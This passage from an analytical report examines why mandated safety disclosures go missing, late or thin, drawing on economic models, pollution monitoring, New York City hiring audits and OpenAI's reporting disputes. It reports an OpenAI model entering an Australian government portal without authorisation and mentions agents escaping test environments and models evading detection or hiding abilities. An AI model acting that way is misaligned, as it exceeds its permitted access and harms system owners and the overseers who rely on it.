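*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) and *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) both model this problem. They compare voluntary publication with a rule that companies must publish the results of any product tests they run. In both models, customers can't see whether a company has run a test.

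Suppose 40 developers are each about to sell a new model, and half of the models would pass a safety test. A model that customers know has passed would earn $130 million, and one they know has failed would earn $70 million. A model that nobody has tested would earn the average, $100 million. Twenty of the developers can run the test for $5 million each, while the other 20 don't have the staff to run it.

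If publication is voluntary and the first 20 developers test, the ten that pass publish their results and the ten that fail say nothing. Customers then see 30 silent developers, including the 20 that never tested. These 30 developers' models are worth $90 million on average, so that is what customers pay. A developer that tests has an even chance of earning $130 million or $90 million, for an average of $105 million after the $5 million cost of the test. That is more than the $90 million it would earn without testing, so it is better off testing.

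Now suppose the law requires developers to publish the results of any test they run, and everyone obeys. Customers know that a developer that publishes nothing has no bad result to hide, so they pay it $100 million. A developer that tests has an even chance of earning $130 million or $70 million. That averages $100 million, or $95 million after the cost of the test, so a developer is better off not testing.

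| | Publication is voluntary | Any result must be published |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings without testing | $90 million | $100 million |
| Average earnings after testing | $110 million | $100 million |
| The same, less the cost of the test | $105 million | $95 million |
| More profitable choice | Test | Don't test |

More generally, let p be the chance of passing, H the earnings after a published pass, U the earnings of a silent developer and T the cost of the test. When publication is voluntary, testing pays if

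p × (H − U) > T

In the example, the left side is 0.5 × $40 million, or $20 million, well above the $5 million cost. Under the publication rule, the developer also has to count the loss from a published failure. A $30 million gain and a $30 million loss are equally likely and cancel out, so even a very cheap test isn't worth running.

In Matthews and Postlewaite's model, every seller can test for free, so customers suspect that any silent seller has tested and failed. Sellers respond by testing and publishing every result, as in Grossman's example of the apples. A publication rule can stop this by giving customers a reason to believe that a silent seller hasn't tested. The public can then end up with less information than it would have had without the rule.

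Polinsky and Shavell allowed for the cost of testing and found that a publication rule has two opposing effects. It is better for customers once companies have the information, but companies gather more information when they are free to hide bad results. Either effect can be larger, so the models don't show that publication rules are generally harmful. In the example, voluntary publication leaves customers unaware of ten failed tests, but the ten developers know about the failures and could fix their models.

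### When companies test anyway

The simplest remedy is to require developers to run the test as well as publish the results. But a developer that skipped the test in the example would save $5 million, so the expected penalty for skipping it would have to exceed that. California's maximum fine of $1 million would not be enough on its own.

The law would also have to define what counts as a test. Otherwise, the developer could spend $1 million on an easy test that any model would pass. Customers would learn nothing from the result and would still pay $100 million, leaving the developer with $99 million instead of the $95 million it could expect from the harder test. This is why Arnold and Llerena want minimum standards for risk assessments.

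The EU AI Act comes closer to this remedy than California's law does. Article 55(1)(a) requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. California requires large developers to write and follow a safety framework describing how they assess catastrophic risk, so they decide for themselves which tests they must run.

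Companies may also test because they need the results. Suppose a test has a 50% chance of finding a fault, and fixing that fault before release would save $20 million in later repairs. The test saves $10 million on average, which is more than its cost, so the developer will run it even if it has to publish the result. AI developers have many such reasons to test, since they need to know what a model can do before they can sell it. A publication rule is most likely to discourage tests that are useful mainly to outsiders, such as tests for dangers to people who aren't customers.

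Liability can have the same effect. Polinsky and Shavell found that if a company must pay for all the harm its product causes, whether or not it was careless, voluntary and mandatory disclosure lead to the same result. Customers know they will be compensated, so they don't pay less for a risky product, and the company gains nothing by hiding the risk. This is hard to apply to the catastrophes in the state AI laws, because the harm could exceed what a company is able to pay.

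Customers could also refuse to buy untested models, or pay much less for them. If an untested model earned less than $95 million in the example, the developer would test even under the publication rule.

### Pollution monitors that went offline

An organisation has the strongest reason to skip a test when it can predict a bad result. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) looked for this behaviour among the state and local governments that measure air pollution in the United States. These governments have to show the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that their air meets national standards. Many also forecast pollution, so they know in advance which days are likely to produce high readings.

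A monitor can usually miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings each quarter, and the EPA ignores the missing days. Suppose the true level of fine particles at a monitor is 10 micrograms per cubic metre on 80 days of a quarter and 60 on the other ten. The average for the quarter is 15.6, above the annual standard of 15 used in the study. If the monitor is off on the ten bad days, the recorded average falls to 10, and the monitor has still taken 89% of its readings. The standard applies to a three-year average, so this would have to happen repeatedly to change the official result.

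Mu and colleagues also present a formal model in which an agency faces one penalty for each bad day it reports and another for missing data. Both penalties rise more steeply as the numbers grow. The model predicts that the agency will report no bad days until it has reported all its good ones. It will report everything only if leaving out a single day would be worse for it than recording and reporting its last bad day.

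A gap in the data from a monitor on the roof of a Jersey City fire station prompted the study. In September 2013, lane closures at the nearby George Washington Bridge caused five days of traffic jams. The monitor recorded nothing for 13 days around that time, its longest gap since the state installed it. The EPA investigated and attributed the gap to an equipment malfunction.

Mu and colleagues checked whether the monitor tended to be off when the local government had issued a pollution alert, rather than trying to settle what had happened that week. The monitor normally recorded data on 88% of days. In the weeks around 21 alerts between 2007 and 2014, that share fell by ten percentage points, and on the alert days it fell by about 28.

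They then tested 1,359 monitors in 167 counties, comparing how each behaved around real alerts and around randomly chosen dates. Fourteen metropolitan areas had clusters of monitors with suspicious gaps. Within a given state, a monitor was 64% more likely to have suspicious gaps if its county was already violating a federal standard, where a bad reading could do more harm. Estimates from satellite data and neighbouring monitors suggested that the air was dirtier than usual on the days the suspicious monitors missed, but not on the days other monitors missed.

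EPA officials suggested that local agencies may take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for expected pollution. This could explain the timing, but it is harder to see why agencies would do it more often in counties that were breaking the standards. Still, the study found only patterns in the data, not direct evidence of intent.

An accurate reading can still mislead if an organisation knows when the test will take place. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) studied places where monitors ran only one day in six, on a schedule known in advance. Satellite data showed significantly worse air on unmonitored days, because pollution fell briefly whenever the monitors were running.

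Both studies are about governments, so they don't show how often AI companies avoid tests. But an AI developer can also anticipate a bad result, since informal checks during training may show how a formal evaluation will go. It also usually decides when to run the evaluation and on which version of the model. Mu and colleagues propose replacing missing readings with estimates from other sources, so that a gap no longer improves an area's record. An AI authority could do something similar by running a missing evaluation itself, which the European Commission has the power to do.

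### Absent reports in New York City

A legally required evaluation report can be absent, late, or thin (missing information readers need to judge the system). To confirm that a required report is absent, outsiders have to search the web for it and know that the company had to publish one.

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires certain employers to have an independent auditor check their hiring software every year for differences in how it treats people by race and sex. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell job seekers that it uses the software. Requiring the audit itself should prevent employers from avoiding publication by not testing.

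But the law applies only if the software "substantially assist[s] or replace[s]" human judgment. The city's rules define this as relying on the software's output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges for itself whether it meets this definition, and two employers with identical software can have different duties because their managers rely on it to different degrees.

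For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for the required documents in October and November 2023, as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit, 13 had published a notice to job seekers, and only 11 had published both. Some employers may have had no reason to publish anything at the time, because 124 were not advertising a job in the city. But the results for the other 267 were similar, with 14 audits and 12 notices.

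Because of null compliance, the researchers could count the employers that complied but not those that broke the law. They listed seven possible reasons for a missing document. Some are lawful: the employer might not use software that the law covers, or might email its notices to applicants. Others are probably breaches, such as when an employer uses covered software but has never heard of the law, or has paid for an audit and decided not to publish it. An employer may also have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law doesn't cover its software.

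The team also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One of the others said it used such software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York City to comply with the law. That is a lawful way to avoid publishing an audit, and it may protect applicants, but the public learns nothing about the software.

Some employers appear to have withheld bad results. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for audits of software covered by the law and then declined to publish them. They also said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, failed the four-fifths rule. This common test divides the selection rate for each group by the rate for the group selected most often, and a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. One employer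 had removed from its website an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have stopped using the software in the city.

The law doesn't require software to reach 0.8, but an employer that publishes a lower figure gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. The city's maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year. If publishing a bad audit would add more than that to an employer's expected legal costs, the employer would save money by not publishing it, even if it were fined every day. The law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement, so the true maximum could be higher.

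Frontier developers are less able to stay silent in this way when they release a model to the public. OpenAI, for example, accepts that California's law applies to it, since it states in its safety framework that the document is the one the law requires. But outsiders can't see how much computing power a less open company used to train a model, which can determine whether the law covers that company. They also can't easily tell whether an update to an existing model is a substantial modification, which requires a new transparency report.

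### Absent or not yet due in the EU

The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a detailed summary of their training data. Like an evaluation report, this summary is a public document about a model that anyone can see has been released. Unlike an evaluation report, it can't be avoided by not testing, because the developer had to gather the data to build the model. The requirement is therefore a useful check on whether developers publish required information when they already have it.

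AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found 39 public summaries shortly after the European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and estimated that about 20 more were missing. If each summary covered one model, about a third of the required summaries were missing a year after the duty to publish them began.

Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received formal requests about missing summaries later that month, and that these companies had also taken no part in informal talks with the Commission's AI Office about compliance. They had to explain how they were following EU copyright rules and provide the missing summaries. A request for information is not a finding that a company broke the law. This count of companies can't be compared directly with the earlier count of models.

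Some companies without summaries may not have been late. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duty to publish them began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 for models released before the duty began. A company that released one model in July 2025 and another in September 2025, and had published neither summary by August 2026, would be about 11 months late with the second and have almost a year left for the first. AI Accountability Lab left the older models out of its count of missing summaries.

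Outsiders can tell whether a required summary is missing much better here than in New York City, because they can see that a model is on the market and usually when the company released it, and there is less dispute about what the law covers. Companies still have a reason not to publish, since copyright holders could use a detailed summary to find out whether a developer had trained on their work.

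### Late reports

To check whether an evaluation report was late, an outsider needs to know when it was due and when it was published. In California, a transparency report is due by the day the developer deploys the model, and that date is usually easy to find. The publication date can be harder to establish, because the company can change its website later and chooses the date printed on the report.

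Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found that employers and auditors often posted a new New York City bias audit at the same web address as the old one, which removed the evidence of the earlier audit. The dates matter because an employer may not use the audited software if the latest audit is more than a year old. The researchers started saving permanent copies, but one audit disappeared from the web before they had preserved it, and they had to drop it from their study. A public collection of the audits would have solved the problem, but the city does not keep one.

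A strict deadline can also make reports worse. According to Arnold and Llerena, METR and other organisations that evaluate models have argued that tying reports to a launch encourages developers to rush their tests, and would prefer reports at regular intervals. A developer short of time before a launch can publish a full report late or a thin one on time. The thin report may seem safer to the developer, because anyone can notice that a report is late but few people can recognise that it is thin.

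### Thin reports

By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 bias audits, published in 44 reports. The work took hundreds of hours. They concluded that the audits were inadequate for judging whether the software was biased, partly because many applicants had not stated their race or sex and partly because some audits used test data instead of records of real applicants.

Missing data can hide a failure. Suppose hiring software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The ratio of their selection rates is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8, which just meets the four-fifths rule. Suppose the software also selects 10 of another 50 applicants, who didn't state their sex. If all 50 are women, the software selects 50 of 150 women, or about 33%, and the true ratio is 0.67, which fails the rule. Readers can see this risk only if the audit states how many applicants it left out, and some audits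 didn't make this clear.

Even a regulator needs expertise and effort to find faults in a published report. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the city's AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. These are not proven breaches, but the difference shows how much a quick official check can miss. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

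The city relied mainly on complaints, but when state auditors called its hotline about hiring software, 75% of their calls never reached the department. Applicants also usually can't tell whether an employer uses software that the law covers. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", and the department agreed to most of the recommendations, which included better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the software where appropriate.

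### OpenAI's own rules

The main public claims that a developer has broken SB 53 come from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, and are about the promises in the developer's safety framework. The nonprofit's founder, Tyler Johnston, said of developers, "It’s totally up to them to choose what the rules are." California then requires them to follow the rules they chose.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026 and rated its cybersecurity risk as "high". *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project's first claim concerned safeguards rather than a missing report. The group accused OpenAI of omitting safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required at the "high" level, such as those meant to stop a model from acting deceptively or hiding its abilities.

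OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It added that it was "confident" in its compliance with SB 53. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI read the rule as requiring the safeguards only after a positive test result, but said it had no definitive way to measure this kind of independence. It relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project argued that these couldn't prove the model lacked the ability, especially since an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks independently. Even if OpenAI was right about this model, a rule that applies only after a positive result gives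 a developer little reason to build a better test.

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it described as the document that California's law requires. The framework sets out four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control over a model. It defines three tiers of increasing danger for each risk except harmful manipulation. For instance, a model in the second tier for loss of control can reliably evade detection in a variety of evaluations.

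*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published no tiers for the three major models it released after May: a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project counted this as at least three breaches. If a court agreed and treated each release as one violation, the maximum fine would be $3 million.

OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It had published evaluations of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, including the finding that Astra had reached the highest level of cybersecurity risk. The company described the older framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer one as an explanation of how its practices meet legal requirements. But the Midas Project points out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, so the published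 evaluations couldn't cover that risk.

The newer framework's wording supports both sides. OpenAI promises to use the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory and says it is still developing a way to assess manipulation. These qualifications would help it defend omitting a rating for manipulation or loss of control more than omitting one for cyberattacks. But OpenAI also says it reviews the tiers for each kind of risk when it decides whether the remaining danger is acceptable.

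As of December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a finding on either claim. In February, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, Nolan reported.

OpenAI's public reports on the three models omit the tiers. Only the company's staff, or an investigator with the power to demand documents, can find out whether OpenAI rated the models privately. If it did, it may have left required results out of its transparency reports. If it didn't, it would have to show that its framework allowed it to release the models without the ratings.

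## How reports are delayed or lost inside the organisation

A report can go missing without anyone deciding to withhold it, because the information never reaches a person with the duty and the authority to send it. Becker's model, by contrast, treats a missing report as a choice. Outsiders can't distinguish a rating that a company decided to withhold from one that nobody remembered to publish.

An event is reported only if staff notice it, judge it reportable, pass the finding up and file a report. If each of these four steps works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the company sends about 66% (0.9⁴) of the reports it owes. If each works 80% of the time, it sends about 41%. The company can fall this far short without anyone hiding anything, and a higher fine will help only if it leads managers to fix one of the steps.

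### Events that nobody notices

AI developers run far more tests than their staff can read. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). At that scale a company depends on automatic alarms, which won't go off for behaviour that nobody has set them to detect.

Searching old records is expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that by early October 2026, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models review about 50 petabytes of data. A month at that rate costs about $15 million, which is 15 times California's maximum fine for failing to report an incident. A company that considered only money might prefer not to look, so weak monitoring can be partly deliberate.

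### Anomalies that come to seem normal

Staff who see a warning can also gradually stop treating it as one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happens in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because rubber rings called O-rings failed to seal it.

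Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights. The design did not allow for such damage, so the first case was an anomaly. They studied it and concluded that the seals had enough margin to tolerate the damage, and the shuttle flew again safely. Each safe flight then seemed to confirm that some damage was acceptable, and the engineers judged later cases by that new standard. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

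Diane Vaughan's book on the Challenger disaster concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules and believed the risk was acceptable. She had expected to find that they knowingly broke the rules to keep to the launch schedule. In her account, pressure to launch affected decisions by changing what people regarded as normal. The book reconstructs a single disaster, so it can't show how common this process is. Not everyone had come to accept the danger, since engineers at the company that made the boosters objected to a cold-weather launch the night before.

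If a developer's agents often leave their test environments, the first escape would probably alarm everyone, but by the thirtieth the staff might log it as a known problem. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its silence over the German wiki, saying the activity resembled behaviour it had already reported. The state laws' condition of "materially increased catastrophic risk" is especially easy to erode this way, because people tend to judge an increase against what they are used to.

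### Responsibility split between teams

The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster found that the officials who made the final decision to launch did not know about the engineers' objection. Lower-level managers had heard it, but they thought they had resolved the matter and did not pass it on.

At an AI developer, the security team may discover an intrusion while the safety team understands the model, the lawyers know the deadline and the executives decide what to tell a government. Each team can do its work properly and assume that another has sent the report. California, New York and Illinois put the duty to report on the developer, not on a named employee, so the company has to decide who will file the report. If it never does, the report can be late even if dozens of people know about the incident.

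### Findings that nobody writes down

Legal advice can delay or block information inside a company even when everyone means to obey the law. In the United States, attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of a lawsuit, and a related rule protects documents prepared for litigation. After a cyberattack, companies therefore often have a lawyer direct the technical investigators, hoping that a court will treat their findings as part of the legal work.

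Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed lawyers, investigators and others who respond to cyberattacks for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often told investigators to leave out recommendations, or to write no report at all. Lawyers also limited contact between the investigators and the client's staff, and restricted who inside the company could see the conclusions. The lawyers had some reason for caution, since courts had ordered several companies to give their investigators' reports to the people suing them. But these restrictions may mean that the employees who have to fix the problem never learn exactly what went wrong.

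Legal privilege protects communications, not the underlying facts, so a privileged investigation doesn't remove a duty to report. But it can delay the report and make it less informative. For example, the European Code of Practice calls for an analysis of root causes, which is hard to write if the investigators gave their findings only orally. If an authority later asks when the company knew about the incident, it may also have few documents that show this.

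Schwarcz and colleagues proposed keeping investigators' work confidential whether or not a lawyer is involved, while requiring companies to disclose specified technical evidence. Insurers could also give companies a reason to record their findings. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major AI claim. A company that did not record its findings could then lose its payout. This would not help with incidents that cost the company little and led to no claim.

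### What a reminder can show

A randomised trial published in the BMJ in 2014 gives some idea of how much non-reporting comes from neglect. Maruani and colleagues emailed researchers who had completed trials of treatments already on the market and reminded them of their duty to post the results. A control group received no email. Six months later, 24% of the trials in the reminded group had results on the registry, compared with 14% in the control group, according to *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards*.

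Recipients were chosen at random, so the email probably caused most of the ten-point difference. Without it, about 86 of every 100 trials would have stayed unreported. The email led to results being reported for ten of those 86, or about 12%.

The researchers who responded to the email had probably forgotten about the duty to post results, never heard of it or kept putting the work off. The email did not make posting any easier, so if all the researchers had already weighed up reporting and decided against it, a message telling them what they already knew should have changed very little. But some may have taken the email as a sign that somebody was watching and responded because they thought they were more likely to be caught, as Becker's model would predict.

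The other 76% may not have been hiding anything, since some emails may have reached the wrong person and some researchers may have needed more than six months. Reminders can have little effect even when people have little to hide. Registering a trial doesn't involve revealing its results, but in a 2023 study of unfinished registrations at a German trial registry, only 11% were complete five weeks after an email reminder, compared with 4% of those without a reminder.

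The BMJ trial gives a rough minimum for how much non-reporting is due to neglect, but it doesn't estimate how much is intentional. The FDA's 2026 messages to trial sponsors can't improve on this, because they combined a reminder with an implied threat from an agency that can impose fines, and the FDA has described no control group.

### The Medicare portal, step by step

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal model about government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The model gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that the agency Services Australia runs, and read non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model saw any individual's records, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026).

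On 23 November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Together with press reports, they show where the delays occurred. The dates below are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model enters the portal | – |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
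| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 1 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the agency that leads on cybersecurity | 4 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident | 4 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 5 |

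TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates OpenAI's discovery one day earlier, to 11 August. Press reports usually say that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia, counting from 18 June, the date of the breach in the United States.

Almost two-thirds of the time between the breach and the email passed before anyone at OpenAI noticed the breach. A deadline like those in the AI laws would not have shortened this period, because it would not yet have started running. OpenAI then knew about the breach for 29 days before the email went out. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, although the breach may well not have met that definition.

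OpenAI first explained the 29 days as time spent "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It apologised in writing on 28 September, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised in person to a parliamentary committee on 6 October. Kwon told the committee that staff had been "thinking about this as a technical situation" and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. If that is right, the information reached only people who could send an email but would not think of telephoning a minister.

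The wait didn't produce a complete account either. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords. But according to Anews, OpenAI later said the model had accessed credentials, among other things. If both accounts are accurate, the first notice was wrong about something any security team would want to know, even after a month of checking. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had learned it was "better to inform even with partial information". The European Code already allows a company's first report to be incomplete.

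OpenAI also sent its notice to a poorly chosen inbox, one meant for members of the public who find security flaws, and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". Services Australia checked the inbox only once a day, and the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, said it tended to receive hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived, and a weekend then passed before they began checking whether the weakness was real. This was slow for a notice from a large company that its own model had already been inside the system, though it might be a sensible way to treat a tip from a stranger.

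The government's systems had not detected the breach in June, and Kwon agreed with the committee that it might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email arrived. Information Age reports that once officials knew, some worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

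Nobody has found that OpenAI broke an Australian reporting law by staying silent about the incident for 29 days. Disclosure of such incidents was voluntary there, as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* points out, though the government now plans to require it.

HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a summary of other outlets' reporting compiled partly by AI, says the agent broke no current law during the breach. It also says the police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so they had not established whether one occurred.

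### Telling neglect from concealment

An investigator trying to distinguish neglect from concealment can ask who knew about the event, what they wrote and whether the company's other disclosures went out on time. In the Gree case, the first question is enough to identify concealment, because the executives knew about the fires. The missing report would have been neglect if only one engineer had seen the complaints and passed them to a manager who never read them.

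OpenAI's case is harder to judge. Its security team knew about the breach by 12 August, but the published evidence doesn't establish who else at the company knew by September. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics. Either Altman knew about the breach and passed up a chance to tell the government in person, or the news hadn't reached him after about three weeks. The released documents come from the Australian government, so they are a better guide to what OpenAI told officials than to what its employees told each other.

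Comparing delays across a company's disclosures can help distinguish a slow process from deliberate delay. A company that reports minor faults within days but takes months to report embarrassing ones is probably delaying them on purpose. If everything is late by about the same amount, the process is more likely to be at fault. For instance, medical device makers' reports of deaths were late less often than their reports of malfunctions, which fits slow paperwork better than a habit of holding back the worst news, at least among the reports they eventually filed.

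Six days after emailing Services Australia, OpenAI published its disclosure framework with six reports, none of which appears to describe the Medicare breach. According to Tom's Hardware, the framework puts such cases on a slower track, which could explain the omission even if OpenAI was not being selective. Information Age reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. An investigator with OpenAI's records could compare how long OpenAI took to notify each organisation after discovering the incident, and see whether Australia waited unusually long.

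The evidence so far fits slow and badly directed handling better than concealment. Australia hadn't noticed the breach, so a company determined to hide it could have simply not sent the email. But a technical email to a minor inbox attracts much less attention than a call to a minister, and someone at OpenAI may have preferred it for that reason.

Neglect can also turn into concealment. If an employee discovers in May that the company should have reported an incident in February, filing the report means admitting to a missed deadline, and that admission gets more awkward every week. Weak monitoring can also be deliberate, so an authority needs to ask about the decisions behind it, such as whether managers turned down a request for better alarms.

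### Why the remedies differ

Where neglect delays reports, companies need practical changes, such as better alarms, a named person who must file, and permission to send an incomplete first report. Kwon said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training tests, which let it tell the government of New South Wales about a later incident within 48 hours. This was a single case, and heavy public criticism of the company may also have prompted the faster report. The receiving authority also needs staff to watch its contact point around the clock, or an early report may sit unread.

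These changes would not have made Gree's executives report, because they already knew they had to. Deterring concealment requires a better chance of detection or a larger penalty. But if an authority treats neglect as concealment and threatens heavier fines, lawyers may have staff write even less down, which makes the next report easier to lose.

An authority can't send a reminder about an incident it has never heard of, but it could require every developer to submit a signed statement each quarter listing any incidents it had found, even if there were none. OSHA similarly requires injury summaries from employers where nobody was hurt. The person signing would have to ask each team, which should turn up some forgotten incidents. An executive who wanted to hide an incident would have to sign a false statement, which prosecutors could use as evidence of intent.

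## Lighter treatment for companies that report themselves

A company that missed a reporting deadline months ago may stay silent because it expects the same fine for filing late as for being caught. An authority can change this with a safe harbour, a rule that reduces or removes liability for companies that report promptly and in good faith. But leniency can also weaken deterrence, because a company that knows it will face only a small penalty if it confesses has less reason to avoid the violation in the first place.

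### How large the discount should be

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) showed that an authority can offer lower fines to violators who report themselves without weakening deterrence, provided it sets the discount correctly. Suppose a company has broken a rule that carries a $10 million fine, and the authority has a 10% chance of finding out. The expected fine for staying silent is $1 million. If the fine for companies that report themselves is slightly below $1 million, the company can expect to pay less by coming forward.

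Let V be the full fine for the violation, r the reduced charge for a company that reports itself, and q the detection probability. A company that considers only expected cost reports when

r ≤ q × V

A company deciding whether to break the rule still expects to pay about $1 million if it does. With or without the discount, it will break the rule if the saving is $1.5 million and obey it if the saving is $800,000.

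Self-reporting lets the authority spend less on investigations and learn about more violations. Suppose 1,000 companies are subject to the rule, 100 have broken it, and the authority investigates one company in ten for $200,000 each. Without self-reporting, it spends $20 million and catches about ten offenders, who pay $100 million in total. If all 100 offenders report themselves and pay $1 million each, the authority collects the same amount but investigates only a tenth of the other 900 companies, for $18 million. It also learns about 100 violations instead of about ten, and an early report may let somebody limit the harm.

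The authority still has to investigate, because if q fell to zero, companies would have no financial reason to pay even a small charge. Waiving the fine completely would weaken deterrence, because the company that stood to save $800,000 could break the rule, confess and keep the money.

Kaplow and Shavell give several reasons why people don't report their own violations even when the law offers a discount. The discount may be too small, and some people underestimate the risk of being caught or don't know that they have broken a rule. Others know that they are especially unlikely to be caught. A company with a 1% chance of a $10 million fine has an expected fine of $100,000, so it won't pay $1 million to confess. Charging everyone who confesses the same amount therefore works worst for the best-hidden violations, which could easily include an AI incident that leaves no trace outside the developer's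 computers.

An authority can partly solve this by varying the discount. Kaplow and Shavell argue that someone who confesses should get a much larger discount when the police have little evidence than when they already have a strong case. They thought actual discounts were often too small to persuade people to come forward.

### The US environmental audit policy

Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had an Audit Policy that waives or reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. The agency can still charge a company for the money it saved by breaking the rules, which stops companies from profiting by delaying an expensive repair and reporting the violation later.

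The policy is meant to encourage companies to look for violations as well as report them. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), a study of the policy, explains that companies might prefer not to look because investigating may make a regulator more likely to learn of the problem, for example if the discovery prompts a disgruntled employee to speak up.

Suppose a company has an undiscovered violation that carries a $10 million fine, and an internal audit would raise the chance of the EPA learning about it from 5% to 15%. Without a discount for self-reporting, the audit raises the company's expected fine from $500,000 to $1.5 million. If reporting the violation reduced the fine to $400,000, finding it would be cheaper than remaining ignorant, not counting the cost of the audit. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer deciding whether to search its old test records for incidents.

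*Big Field, Small Potatoes* found that the violations companies disclosed under the policy were typically minor and often involved reporting requirements. So a large number of disclosures doesn't show that the policy gets companies to disclose serious violations. Companies may have had few serious violations, or may have judged the discount too small to justify disclosing them.

Companies also seem to need pressure from the regulator before they will use the policy. Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2008) cites earlier research, including their own, which found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced more inspections and enforcement. Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts this link, though not every study of the policy has found it. More inspections raise q, which raises the expected penalty for staying silent and makes the discount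 more attractive. An authority that offers leniency in place of inspections may therefore receive few reports.

Toffel and Short then asked whether facilities behaved better after reporting themselves. They compared 688 facilities that disclosed violations with more than 19,000 that did not, matching them by industry and by their record of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years. Accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank, fell by 20% at the facilities that disclosed, relative to the others, or about 0.35 fewer releases a year at facilities that had averaged 1.7.

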